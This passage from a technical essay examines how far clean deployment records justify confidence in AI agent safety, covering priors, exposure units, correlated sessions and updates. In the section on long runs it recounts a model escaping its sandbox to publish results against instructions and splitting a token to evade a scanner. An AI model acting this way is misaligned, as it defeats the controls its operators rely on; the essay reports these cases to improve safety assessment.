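The gap remains after a failure. With one failure, the uniform prior requires 9,229 demands in total, and the conservative priors require between about 52,000 and 63,000. Salako and Muhammad also cite a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that, once the fault is fixed, it is more conservative to keep the failure and the earlier successes in the count and assume the fix did nothing than to restart the count from zero.

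### Software that may have no faults

The most powerful prior belief is that the failure rate may be exactly zero. This is reasonable for some software. For example, a program that shuts down a reactor when a temperature passes a limit may be simple enough for its designers to have got it completely right. *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018) calls software "perfect" if it will never fail however long it runs. It argues that the perfection of a simple program can be easier to believe than a claim that a complicated program fails once in a billion uses.

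Let f be the probability that the program is free of faults, and q its failure rate if it isn't. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* gives the chance of surviving n uses as

f + (1 − f)(1 − q)^n.

Only the second term shrinks as n grows, so the chance of survival never falls below f. In the formula for conservative inference, belief in a fault-free program means setting e to zero. Enough clean operation then brings confidence in any bound above zero as close to certainty as anyone likes.

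The effect on predictions is large. If an assessor could give the agent in the example an even chance of having no faults, the worst-case chance that its next 10 million sessions are all clean would be 83%, and about 52% for the next billion. The uniform prior gives 50% and 1%.

However, much of this comes from the prior. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) say that if an assessor is 95% confident that a program has no faults, n clean hours make another 10n clean hours likely. The worst-case chance that those further hours will be clean works out at about 96%, but the prior alone justified 95% before the program had run. Salako and Muhammad also note that if the assessor's only stated belief is the probability of fault-freeness, a single failure reduces the worst-case chance of future success to zero.

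Engineers use the idea most convincingly for backup systems. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) considers a conventional protection system paired with a backup that is extremely simple and thoroughly analysed. Suppose the first system fails once in a thousand demands and there is a 1% chance that the backup is imperfect. Even if an imperfect backup always failed whenever the first system did, the pair would fail at most once in 100,000 demands on average. Multiplying these two numbers is legitimate because it doesn't assume that the two systems fail independently, as multiplying the failure rates of two ordinary programs would.

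### Could anyone defend such a prior for a language model?

A failure rate of exactly zero is implausible for a language model, because such models usually generate text by drawing each piece at random from a distribution that gives nearly any continuation some chance. An assessor could make the weaker claim that the model is "quasi-perfect", the term Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues use in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand…* for a system close enough to perfect for practical purposes. The assessor would still have to justify assigning a high probability to a very low failure rate.

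In conventional software, that probability comes from understanding the design. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such understanding infeasible at present for machine learning, because developers produce a system's behaviour by training and can't follow its internal workings in detail. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting instead from the fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that turned out after long use to have no safety faults. Nobody has an encouraging figure for language models, and Anthropic's finding that some of its models were willing to take harmful actions to complete a task is evidence against a high one.

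A developer might point instead to the clean records of its earlier models. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues studied this argument for conventional software. They started with an assessor who has a 5% doubt that at least 90% of the programs from a development process are perfect. In a simplified model, ten earlier programs with 10,000 clean tests each reduce the doubt to 2.1%. Running a million tests on each makes almost no difference, but 50 programs reduce the doubt to 0.05%. A developer of large models has only a few earlier models to cite, however many sessions each has run. In a more realistic model with very limited prior beliefs, the ten clean records raise the doubt from 5% to 5.7%. A process that produces reliable but imperfect programs explains the clean records just as well as one that produces perfect programs, and the worst case gives that explanation more weight. Stronger prior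 beliefs can reverse this result, but the developer would have to justify those too.

Suppose the assessor falls back on a weaker belief that pre-release tests might support, such as a 50% chance that the agent fails at most once in a million sessions. The example record then gives 95% confidence in a bound of 1.3 in a million, more than four times the zero-failure bound of 3 in 10 million. The worst-case confidence in that original bound is zero. Even the 50% figure may be hard to defend. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies one of the leading methods for measuring confidence to a safety case about AI and cyber misuse, and finds it useful for comparative judgements even if it can't give an absolute probability for the main claim. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) also shows that if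 an assessor is unsure whether the trials are independent, further clean tests can eventually lower confidence.

A prior belief that a system is almost perfect is much easier to defend when the system includes something simple placed around the model. The developer in the example could route the agent's network traffic through a small program that blocks every address not on an approved list, and engineers can analyse such a program with traditional methods. Zhao and colleagues based their 90% prior on a similar arrangement, in which simple safety subsystems don't use machine learning. But the resulting confidence applies to the agent and the filter together, not to the agent alone.

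## Choosing what to count: conversations, tokens or agent-hours

Most of the failure rates given so far for the example agent have been rates per session. The developer could also count hours or tool calls, and the same six months would then give different 95% bounds:

| Unit | Exposure | Zero-failure bound |
|---|---|---|
| Session | 10 million | 3.0 in 10 million |
| Agent-hour | 2.5 million | 1.2 in a million |
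| Tool call | 200 million | 1.5 in 100 million |

The three bounds agree for an average session of 15 minutes and 20 tool calls. The tool-call figure sounds the most impressive, but it is based on the same evidence, divided into smaller units.

The units give different bounds for sessions that aren't of average length. Suppose a customer leaves the agent working for 20 hours. If every session carries the same risk however long it lasts, the bound for this run is 3.0 in 10 million. If every hour carries the same risk, the bound is 2.4 in 100,000, which is 80 times higher. If the log contained some failures, the developer could check whether long sessions had more than their share. A clean record contains none, so the developer has to choose the unit based on an understanding of how the failure would arise.

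### What each unit suits

| Unit | Suits | Misleads because |
|---|---|---|
| Message | A failure complete in one reply, such as a lie about using a tool | Some failures build up over many replies |
| Conversation or session | A failure that depends on the request or the setting | A two-minute session counts the same as a two-day one |
| Token | A slip that could occur anywhere in the text a model writes | Most tokens are old text that the model reads again |
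| Tool call | A single harmful command | Most calls could do no harm |
| Task | A harmful short cut to a goal | Tasks vary enormously in length and difficulty |
| Agent-hour | A failure that could begin at any point in the work | Idle time inflates the total, and some hours may be riskier than others |
| User | A failure that depends on someone's settings or habits | A few people may account for most of the use |
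| Deployment | A decision or change that affects every copy at once | There are very few trials |

*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) uses messages as its unit. OpenAI takes past conversations, replaces the old model's reply with one from a new model, and estimates how often the new model will misbehave after release. This works for banned content and lies about tools, down to a rate of about 1 in 200,000 messages. The method is less suited to failures that develop over a long exchange, because OpenAI simulates only a single response.

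The choice of what to count can even change which product looks safer. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 real sessions for episodes in which a developer visibly objected to what a coding agent had done. Agents inside a code editor had 0.132 episodes per developer message, 2.6 times the rate of 0.051 for command-line agents. The gap per session is much smaller because command-line sessions are longer. The published percentages work out at about 0.85 episodes per editor session and 0.68 per command-line session. But command-line agents more often damaged systems outside the project, such as live cloud services. They had about 34 such episodes in 8,343 sessions, compared with 15 in 12,231 editor sessions, which is more than three times as many per session. Those counts are small, but this comparison is the closest to the failure in the example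 record.

Unlike sessions, tool calls divide the work too finely. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool calls from the service through which other companies build on its models. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, the 200 million tool calls in the example record would include 1.6 million irreversible ones. The bound per irreversible action would be 1.9 in a million, 125 times the bound per tool call.

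A developer may have to count tool calls anyway. Anthropic can't reliably group its business customers' separate requests into sessions, so it can't count the sessions. It also warns that a random sample of tool calls over-represents long workflows.

### Why tokens make a record look enormous

Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) presents data on 4,265 coding-agent sessions by 43 developers. The models wrote 187 million tokens and read 54.9 billion, of which 52.6 billion were earlier session history that a model rereads at every step.

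Zhu and colleagues weren't looking for misbehaviour, but suppose none of these sessions contained a destructive action. The zero-failure bound would be one failure in 18 billion tokens read, one in 62 million tokens written, one in 1,400 sessions or one in 15 developers. All four would be equally correct, so a company could choose the first for a press release because it makes failures look rarest.

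At the same ratio of tokens to tool calls, the example record would include about 25 trillion tokens read, and the bound would be one failure in 8.5 trillion tokens. The real total would probably be lower, because shorter sessions have less history to reread. The developer could improve the bound further by letting the agent keep more history, without learning anything new about its behaviour.

Even tokens written are an unsteady measure. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median researcher at OpenAI generated more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, and the median employee in a legal role 13 times as many. Some of that growth is extra work with extra chances to fail, but not all of it brings extra chances to do something as serious as wiping a stranger's server.

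### Whose hours, and how long a run?

The number of agent-hours depends on which time is counted, so the measure is less solid than it looks. In the data from Zhu and colleagues, the average session stayed open for 8.2 hours. The model generated text for 16 minutes of that and its tools ran for 24, and nearly all the rest was spent waiting for the person. Counting all the time sessions were open, rather than only the time the model or its tools were running, would have overstated the exposure by a factor of about twelve.

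Johnston and colleagues, who studied OpenAI's coding and work agent Codex, counted a gap between responses as working time only if it lasted less than 30 minutes. They added up the time of agents running in parallel, so one person could accumulate more than 24 agent-hours in a day. On 11 June 2026, the median OpenAI employee accumulated 2.5 agent-hours, and an employee at the 99th percentile accumulated about 71.

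Because usage varies this much, the example record's roughly 13,700 agent-hours a day could come from 5,500 people like that median employee or from fewer than 200 like the heaviest users. If the failure depends on something about the user, such as a habit of granting the agent every permission it requests, the bound is about one user in 1,800 in the first case and one in 65 in the second.

Session length also varies widely around the average. The median session in *TraceLab* had 25 tool calls, close to the invented figure of 20, but the mean was 101 and the top 1% had at least 1,438. *SWE-chat* (2026), a larger collection of almost 18,000 sessions, has a similar mean of about 110. A small number of long sessions therefore accounts for much of the exposure counted in hours or tool calls, but almost none of the exposure counted in sessions.

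Long runs have also grown longer. In interactive use of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, the median stretch of work between user messages stayed at about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that by May, about a quarter of sampled individual Codex users had asked for something that would take a person more than eight hours. The eight hours measure the task's difficulty, and the agent may finish it much faster.

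These studies probably understate the longest runs because they leave out unattended jobs, which are the most likely to run all night. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports about four turns in a typical session, with an average of around ten actions per prompt and sometimes over a hundred. It excludes non-interactive use, which the company calls a substantial share of activity. Johnston and colleagues also exclude agents that run from a batch script.

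### Long runs can fail in new ways

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an incident with a model designed to work alone for very long periods, which the company had given to some of its staff. The model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post the results only on Slack, the company's internal chat, but it followed the contest's instructions, which were to submit to a public GitHub page. It was running in a sandbox that should have blocked outside access. Earlier models had given up at this point, but after an hour this one found a weakness in the sandbox and published the results.

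If the same model had run 10 million sessions with a 15-minute limit, that hour-long search could not have finished in any of them. The record would have been clean, and measuring it in agent-hours would have produced a reassuringly low failure rate, even though the sessions were too short for the failure to occur.

In another case, a scanner stopped the model from using an authentication token, which works like a password. The model split the token in two, disguised the pieces and rejoined them while its program was running. OpenAI notes that each step can look acceptable on its own even when nobody would approve the whole sequence. Someone checking tool calls one by one might have recorded this as several clean trials.

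OpenAI's existing evaluations had missed these failures. The company paused access, built new tests from what it had seen and added a monitor that reviews the whole run. It concluded that an evaluation should match the mix and length of runs in real use. It has since restored limited access and reports no serious circumvention of its safeguards over several weeks. This is a clean record too, but the post doesn't give the number or length of the runs, so an outsider can't calculate a bound from it.

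Even if the record included some long runs, a rate per hour would be right only if the *hazard*, the chance of failing in the next moment given no failure so far, stayed constant. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord suggested that a constant hazard roughly explains how often agents fail at tasks of different lengths. Under a constant hazard, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Later analyses found that success falls more slowly than this on long tasks, and Ord concluded that the hazard probably declines as a task goes on.

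Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that these data can't support that conclusion. Suppose that on half of all tasks an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour without failing, and on the other half it has a 50% chance. Agents then succeed at 70% of one-hour tasks. A single constant hazard would predict 24% for four-hour tasks, but they succeed at 36%, because nearly all the successes come from the easier half. The hazard seems to fall although it is constant within every task. Even a hazard that rises within each task could produce the kind of curve that analysts have fitted.

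The difference is large for the 20-hour run. Suppose every session in the example record lasted exactly 15 minutes, and accumulated risk grows with the length of a run raised to a power k. If the hazard is constant, k = 1 and the factor is 80. If k = 0.6, the low end of the estimates for leading models' failures at tasks, the factor is 14 and the bound for the run is 4.2 in a million. If k = 2, the hazard rises steadily during the run, so the factor is 6,400 and the bound is about 1 in 500.

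Even the first 15 minutes of a long job may not be like a 15-minute job. In four experiments on two open models, Zhao doubled the number of steps requested, and accuracy on the steps that both versions shared was lower in the longer version every time. The longer lists in the prompt seemed to account for the largest part of the effect. These were mistakes on an artificial exercise, and a model that makes more of them won't necessarily become more destructive. But there is some evidence that models also follow safety instructions less reliably on long tasks. OpenAI found its models worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), which analysed more than 3,100 runs, found that forgetting becomes one of the main causes of failure as tasks lengthen. Most of the models in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) did extremely well on single-turn tests, yet many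 drifted from their goals under pressure from the accumulated content of a long context.

One cause of forgetting is compaction, in which the software replaces a session's history with a summary when it becomes too long. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, warns that the summary may drop a safety instruction because the instruction has not yet been relevant to the task. In *TraceLab*, 9.7% of sessions included a compaction. At that share, about 9 million of the example's 10 million sessions would provide no evidence about failures that follow one. The other 970,000 would give a bound of 3.1 in a million for each session with a compaction, ten times the original figure.

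### Counting opportunities

Road-safety researchers have faced the same problem since at least the 1970s. *Development of a common framework for risk exposure data in Europe* examines distance travelled, number of trips and time in traffic as measures of exposure. The choice matters in RAND's self-driving car example. At the 25 miles an hour that Kalra and Paddock assumed, 275 million miles take 11 million hours. At 60 miles an hour on motorways, the same distance takes 4.6 million hours and involves hardly any junctions or pedestrians.

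A more direct approach is to count the occasions on which an accident could happen. The US Federal Highway Administration's list of definitions of risk includes one by Chapman from 1973, the probability that an accident occurs "given the opportunity for one". *Some implications of an event-based definition of exposure to the risk* (2015) treats each such opportunity as a trial. An opportunity might be two road users coming close to each other, or a point where a driver must act to stay on the road, so an empty, straight mile would add little to the count.

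For the agent in the example, a session counts as an opportunity only if it meets three conditions: the agent can reach a third party's system, something is blocking its task, and a destructive action looks like a way past the obstacle. Suppose that 30% of sessions meet the first condition, 2% of those also meet the second, and 10% of those also meet the third. These shares are invented, like the rest of the example. With them, 10 million sessions contain 6,000 opportunities, so the bound is one failure in 2,000 opportunities.

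The forecast for another six months of the same work doesn't change, since 6,000 opportunities at 1 in 2,000 still allow three failures. But suppose the developer launches a product for managing shared servers, in which one session in 100 presents an opportunity. The bound on the new product's failure rate is then 5 in a million sessions, about 17 times the figure the developer would get by carrying over the old rate per session.

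Opportunities are hard to count. A classifier that reads the transcripts will mistake some harmless sessions for opportunities, and if half of the 6,000 are mistakes, the true bound is twice as high. Anthropic believes that many of the apparent data thefts in its sample of tool calls were really evaluations, and it couldn't tell whether the financial trades in the sample ever took place.

It is also easy to define access too narrowly. A developer who counted only sessions with permission to reach outside systems would have excluded OpenAI's sandbox case, because the model had no outside access until it found a way round the restriction. A better count would also include sessions in which an agent that looked for a way to gain access could have found one, although the developer may not know which sessions those are.

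### When a million sessions are one trial

Some failures would involve many copies of an agent at once. People already run agents in groups, and 28.6% of the OpenAI employees studied by Johnston and colleagues ran five or more at once at some point in a single week. If someone sets a hundred agents to work on parts of one project, a bad plan could lead all of them to delete files on the same server. The plan is a single trial for this failure, however many agents carry it out. If the plan turns out to be sound, counting a hundred clean sessions would exaggerate the evidence a hundredfold.

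The same applies to changes that reach every copy together. If the developer revises the agent's standing instructions once a week, it makes 26 revisions in six months. The bound on failures caused by a bad revision is then 11% per revision, whether the agent handled 10 million or 10 billion sessions in that time.

The most extreme case is a decision that comes up once in a whole deployment. Copies of a model share the same trained parameters, so they may all respond in the same way to something that affects them all, such as news that the developer is about to replace the model. One clean deployment then counts as one trial. Putting n = 1 into the formula for the zero-failure bound gives 95%, which rules out almost nothing, and another million sessions of ordinary work wouldn't lower it. Adding five earlier models with clean records would lower it to 39%, if they were similar enough to count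 as trials of the same thing.

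## Dependent trials and a changing system

The rule of three treats the example record as 10 million independent trials of one unchanging agent. In a real service, sessions come in groups with something in common, and the agent that customers use in June differs from the one they used in January. The resulting loss of evidence ranges from negligible to almost total, depending on the details.

### Where the chance comes in

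The bound on failure probability can still be meaningful for a system that always responds to the same input in the same way, such as a conventional program or a language model set to choose its likeliest output every time. Such a system either fails on a given input or it doesn't, but Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) explain in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* that nobody knows which situations will come up, or which of them would trigger an undiscovered fault.

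Suppose the agent always fails in one out of every 5 million situations in its operational profile and never fails in the others. If sessions are independent draws from that profile, each has a 1 in 5 million chance of failure. The chance of 10 million clean sessions is then 14%, the same as for an agent that fails at random at that rate. The bound therefore holds even if the agent's behavior is deterministic, as long as the sessions are drawn independently from the mix of situations that the claim covers.

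Randomness in the agent's output doesn't guarantee independent trials either. If 1,000 sessions start from the same situation, a deterministic agent does the same thing in each, so the developer learns only how it acts in that situation. If the agent's output is partly random, its behavior may vary and the developer learns more from the repeats, but still nothing about other situations.

Independence is a reasonable assumption for some systems. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* gives the example of a system that rarely has to act and returns to the same state between occasions, but few AI agents work this way.

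### Sessions that share a cause

Some sessions are nearly identical because users retry a request or an automated job sends it every hour. Others come from the same customer and share its servers, permissions and habits, and a few large customers may supply most of the traffic. A customer may also launch thousands of sessions from one template of instructions. If the template wrongly describes a stranger's server as disposable, every session starts with that mistake.

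Every session also uses the same model weights (trained parameters), which is why all the sessions provide evidence about one agent. Shared weights alone don't make the sessions dependent, but if a popular software package begins returning a misleading error message, thousands of copies may misread it in the same way on the same morning. Thousands of human engineers would probably react in more varied ways.

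Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, list further causes of dependence between trials in conventional systems. A sequence of inputs can drift into a region where the software fails and stay there for a while. A failure can also corrupt the software's internal state and make another failure more likely. An agent that keeps notes between sessions has this second problem, since a false note can mislead every later session that reads it.

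Statisticians correct for such grouping with the *design effect*. Suppose sessions come in clusters of m, and the correlation between any two sessions in a cluster is r. At r = 0 the sessions are independent, and at r = 1 either all of a cluster fails or none of it does. If the outcome of one session has variance v, the number of failures in a cluster has variance mv from the individual sessions plus m(m − 1)rv from the pairs. Dividing by mv, the variance for independent sessions, gives

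design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r.

The *effective sample size* is the number of sessions divided by the design effect. For the example record in clusters of 50, the results are:

| Correlation r | Design effect | Effective sample size | 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 million | 3.0 in 10 million |
| 0.01 | 1.5 | 6.7 million | 4.5 in 10 million |
| 0.1 | 5.9 | 1.7 million | 1.8 in a million |
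| 0.5 | 25.5 | 390,000 | 7.6 in a million |
| 1 | 50 | 200,000 | 1.5 in 100,000 |

The design effect formula is derived from variances, while the zero-failure bound depends on the probability of seeing no failures, but the formula is still a safe correction when failures are rare. If failures come in bunches of about six, an agent with a given failure rate has only a sixth as many separate occasions on which a failure could appear in its record. For a given correlation, a clean record is most likely when all the bunches are the same size, and the design effect then gives the right bound. If the bunches vary in size, the true bound is lower. For example, if each cluster has its own failure probability, drawn from a Beta distribution, the bound at r = 0.1 is about 0.86 in a million instead of 1.8 in a million.

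When failures are rare, r is roughly the chance that a session fails given that another session in its cluster has failed. Even a small r matters when clusters are large. Suppose 100 customers each supply 100,000 sessions, and a customer that has one failure has a 1% chance of failure in each of its other sessions. The design effect is about 1,000, so the effective sample size is about 10,000 and the bound is about 3 in 10,000. The effective sample size can't exceed the number of customers divided by r, so ten times as many sessions from the same customers would leave the bound almost unchanged, while ten times as many customers with similar usage would lower it to about 3 in 100,000.

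The developer can't estimate r from a clean record because it contains no failures to compare. They could measure how a milder, more common misbehaviour clusters, such as attempts that stop at a password prompt, and assume that destructive actions cluster in the same way. Researchers who test agents on benchmarks can account for clustering more easily because they see failures. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of risks from AI agents, derives many test cases from each of 76 source tasks. To calculate its error margins, it draws 76 tasks at random, allowing repeats and keeping all the cases from each task together, and does this 5,000 times. If the same procedure were applied to a clean record, every sample would contain zero failures.

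Bishop and colleagues say that if failures are rare, independence is a tolerable approximation even when successive trips or miles aren't truly independent. That seems fair for a car, where bad weather might link a few trips, but it is harder to accept for an agent if one template accounts for a tenth of the traffic.

### When more clean runs lower confidence

*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests*, also by Salako and Zhao, replaces independent trials with a model in which each run can depend on the one before. The overall failure probability is x, and the probability that a failure follows another failure is λ. To keep the overall probability at x, a failure must follow a success with probability (1 − λ)x/(1 − x). The chance of n clean runs is then

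(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x)]^(n − 1).

If λ = x, the runs are independent and the chance of a clean record reduces to (1 − x)^n. If λ = 0.9, failures come in bursts that average ten runs, and the bound for the example record rises tenfold to 3 in a million. If λ = 1, every run turns out like the first, so the chance of a clean record is 1 − x however long the record is.

Salako and Zhao then consider an assessor who isn't sure which case applies. Their example uses the target of at most one failure in 10,000 demands set for a protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power plant in Britain. If the tests are independent, about 46,000 without a failure give 99% confidence that the system meets the target. Salako and Zhao imagine three assessors who start out between 60% and 83% sure that it does. Each also gives a 5% probability to positive correlation, where failures cluster, and 5%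 to negative correlation, where failures tend to alternate with successes.

At first, each assessor's worst-case confidence stays close to the figure for independent tests. As clean tests accumulate, it rises more slowly, reaches a peak and then falls towards zero. Salako and Zhao prove that this happens in their model whenever the assessor gives positive correlation any nonzero probability. Allowing for negative correlation makes almost no difference, because a long run without failures is evidence against it.

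Their second paper requires only limited prior beliefs, like those in conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor gives probability t to a failure rate of at most e, and probability d to positive correlation. Leaving negative correlation aside, the worst-case confidence that the rate is below a higher bound b is

t(1 − e)^n / [t(1 − e)^n + (1 − t − d)(1 − b)^n + d(1 − b)].

The last term matters most because it doesn't shrink as n grows. In the worst case, the agent's failure rate is just above the bound and its sessions are perfectly correlated, so a clean record of any length is almost certain.

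The assessor of the example record gave a 50% chance to a failure rate of at most 1 in 100 million, and wanted to know whether the rate was below 3 in 10 million. A 5% doubt about correlation changes the answer as follows:

| Clean sessions | Confidence with no doubt about independence | Confidence with a 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 95% | 86% |
| 18 million | 99% | 89% |
| 100 million | Over 99.9% | 79% |
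| 1 billion | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1% |

Nobody should conclude from a billion clean sessions that an agent is dangerous. Confidence falls because the worst case puts all the assessor's favourable belief at exactly 1 failure in 100 million sessions. An agent that good would still have only a 1 in 22,000 chance of a billion clean sessions, so perfect correlation becomes the better explanation. If the assessor can give some probability to a system with no faults at all, confidence levels off instead. For a reactor protection system that an assessor is 70% sure has no faults, a 5% doubt about correlation would limit confidence to about 93%.

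The result is still a useful warning about very long records. Salako and Zhao suggest two pessimistic explanations that a clean record can't rule out. The tests may have been unusually easy, or the checker may be missing failures. Another billion sessions of the same kind wouldn't help exclude either, so the assessor needs other evidence.

Even slight doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly weaken the conclusion they support. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, a system has passed 100,000 tests without a failure, and its engineering target is one failure in 100,000. If the tests are independent, the 99% upper bound on its failure rate is 4.7 in 100,000. With a 0.35% prior probability that the tests are positively correlated, the bound rises to 1 in 10, about 2,000 times as high. The effect is much milder if the system might have no faults. Because assuming independence sometimes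 does little harm, Salako and Zhao recommend checking each case separately.

A few failures can help an assessor gain confidence in a system, because if it fails once and then succeeds millions of times, its runs can't be perfectly correlated. In an example about self-driving cars, worst-case confidence can then approach certainty, although each extra failure greatly increases the driving needed, and consecutive failures increase it further. But an assessor stays at zero confidence after isolated failures, however many successes follow, if they suspect positive correlation at least as strongly as they believe that the system has met its target.

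### What changes in six months

The model in these papers keeps x and λ fixed, so it can't represent a software update. An AI agent changes in many ways during the life of one product:

- The developer retrains the model or replaces its weights.
- Someone edits the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives at the start of every session.
- The agent gains new tools, such as access to a customer's email or cloud servers.
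- The developer tightens, loosens or repairs the safeguards around it.
- The agent's stored notes about users and projects accumulate.
- Users learn to trust it, give it harder jobs and check its work less.

The tasks people give a model can change even without a new release. Anthropic found that the share of Claude Code sessions spent on debugging fell by nearly half over seven months, while use shifted towards deploying and running code, analysing data and writing documents. An agent that deploys code has more opportunities to damage someone else's server than one that looks for a bug in a file.

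A familiar system can fail immediately in new conditions. The first Ariane 5 rocket, in 1996, reused guidance software that had worked well on Ariane 4. Because the new rocket gained horizontal speed faster, a number became too large for the software to store, and the rocket broke up within a minute of launch. Bishop and colleagues put the control system's chance of destroying the rocket at 100%.

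If the failure rate changes during the six months, a clean record limits only the sum of the failure probabilities across the 10 million sessions, which is at most 3 at 95% confidence. The rate could have been a constant 3 in 10 million, but it could also have been zero for five months and 1.8 in a million in the sixth, or even zero until the last day and then 5.5 in 100,000.

Restarting the count at every change guards against this. A developer who updates the agent monthly would then have only about 1.7 million sessions for the current version, which gives a bound of 1.8 in a million. With weekly updates, the bound would be 7.8 in a million. There would be no bound on the day of a release, even though that is when the developer has to decide whether to release.

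### How much of the old record carries over

Some industrial standards require an identical system in identical conditions for older evidence to count. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, think it reasonable to object that this is too strict. They write that small changes can radically reduce reliability, but rarely do, so the older evidence is still relevant, though it is difficult to work out how relevant.

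A simple compromise is to give older sessions less weight. If each monthly update halves the weight of all earlier sessions, the example record is equivalent to about 3.3 million sessions of the current version, and the bound is 9.1 in 10 million. But nothing in the record justifies halving over any other discount. Discounting also treats every update as making the old evidence slightly less relevant, whereas most updates probably leave it almost fully relevant and an occasional one makes it worthless.

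Another approach, as with the self-driving car that moves to a second city, is to estimate the probability that the new version is no worse than the old one. Salako and colleagues describe six kinds of evidence for such a claim, each with its own reason for doubt. Four of them translate readily to an AI agent:

| Change | Why the agent may be no worse | Why it might be worse anyway |
|---|---|---|
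| A new model, trained with better methods | Such models have usually behaved better | This one may be an exception |
| Retraining to remove a known misbehaviour | The known failures should stop | The fix may cause new ones |
| An extra filter on the agent's actions | Any failure with the filter would also have happened without it | The filter may interfere with something else |
| A move to easier work | Fewer situations cause failures | Someone may have misjudged which work is easy |

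For bug fixes, they would base the doubt on how often similar fixes have reduced reliability. That may be discouraging for AI, because Bishop and colleagues warn that repairs to machine learning systems might make the failure rate go up and down without clear improvement.

The difference between the first and third rows matters because they support claims of different strength. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) calls the stronger claim "unconditional improvement", meaning that whatever the old system's failure rate was, the new one's is probably no higher. An added filter can support this claim, because the filtered agent fails only in situations where the unfiltered agent would also fail. Better training methods usually support only the weaker claim that new kinds of models tend to be better than old ones.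 Under the weaker claim, a very long clean record for the old version can eventually count against the new one, as it could for the car in its second city. In one of the paper's examples, confidence in the new system starts to fall after about 500 million clean demands on the old one.

Under unconditional improvement, more clean history always helps, but only up to a point. Let φ be the probability that the new version is no worse. As the old version's clean record grows without limit, worst-case confidence in the new version approaches

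φ(1 − e)^n / [φ(1 − e)^n + (1 − φ)(1 − b)^n],

where n is the number of clean sessions with the new version. This is the ordinary conservative formula with φ as the prior probability. Before the new version has run at all, an endless clean record for the old one therefore gives a confidence of φ and no more.

Suppose the developer adds a filter to the agent and is 90% sure that the filtered agent is no worse than the old version. If e and b are unchanged and the old version has an endless clean record, the filtered agent needs about 2.6 million clean sessions to reach 95% confidence, or seven weeks at the usual pace. Without the old record, an assessor who starts at 50% would need about 10 million, or six months. The time saved depends on the developer's 90% estimate.

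Such figures involve a lot of judgement. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, who applied a car's winter record to the summer, were 90% confident that summer was no worse because difficult scenarios made up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. Those shares make the belief plausible, but the 90% can't be calculated from them. The study also kept the car's software the same and left software updates to future work.

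### Growing in stages

In the aviation argument, each incident-free period justifies a larger fleet in the next. Bishop and colleagues turn this "bootstrapping" into a calculation. (It is unrelated to the statistical bootstrap, the resampling method used in *AgentS4D*.) They define a *confidence horizon* as the amount of future operation over which the chance of no failure stays above a chosen level. If the assessor starts out 92% sure that the system has no relevant faults and wants 95% confidence of no failure, the horizon is five times the amount of failure-free operation so far.

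With a fleet of constant size, two clean months therefore justify ten more. If the fleet is growing, a clean record justifies a shorter period, because more vehicles will be on the road. If a factory adds vehicles at a steady rate, one clean year justifies only about 1.45 more. If the factory quadruples its output after five years, the justified period drops from 7.2 years to 4.5 and takes three years to recover.

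An AI service may grow faster than that. If its use doubles at regular intervals, it reaches a horizon of five times its past operation in about 2.6 doubling periods, however many years it has run without a failure. For a service that doubles every four months, that is a little over ten months.

Few assessors could be 92% sure that an AI agent has no faults. Bishop and colleagues offer an approximation for the early stages, when a very low failure rate is almost as good as zero. In their example, a decision maker is 80% confident that a self-driving car has at most one accident per 100 million kilometres, and wants 90% confidence that the next stage will pass without an accident. The next stage can then include up to three times as much driving as all the earlier stages combined. One car can drive for a month, then three cars for a month, then nine cars for a month. After those 13 car-months,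 the nine cars can continue for another 4.3 months.

A developer with similar confidence that an agent fails at most once in 100 million sessions could start with 1,000 sessions and reach about a million after five more stages. Beyond a million sessions, the approximation becomes unreliable, because even an agent with that failure rate would have a noticeable chance of failing.

The method assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. Bishop and colleagues think this may hold for a vehicle in a mine or factory, but they expect it to hold for consumer cars under rapid development only for short periods between upgrades. To keep using the method across an upgrade, the developer has to show convincingly that the new version is no less safe than the old one. If they can, treating the old version's record as the new version's will at worst understate the new version's safety.

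Releasing the upgrade in stages is a weak substitute for that evidence. A week's trial on 1% of the example agent's traffic would cover about 3,850 sessions. If all were clean, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about one in 1,300 sessions, so the trial would reveal only fairly common failures.

### A safeguard that was not running

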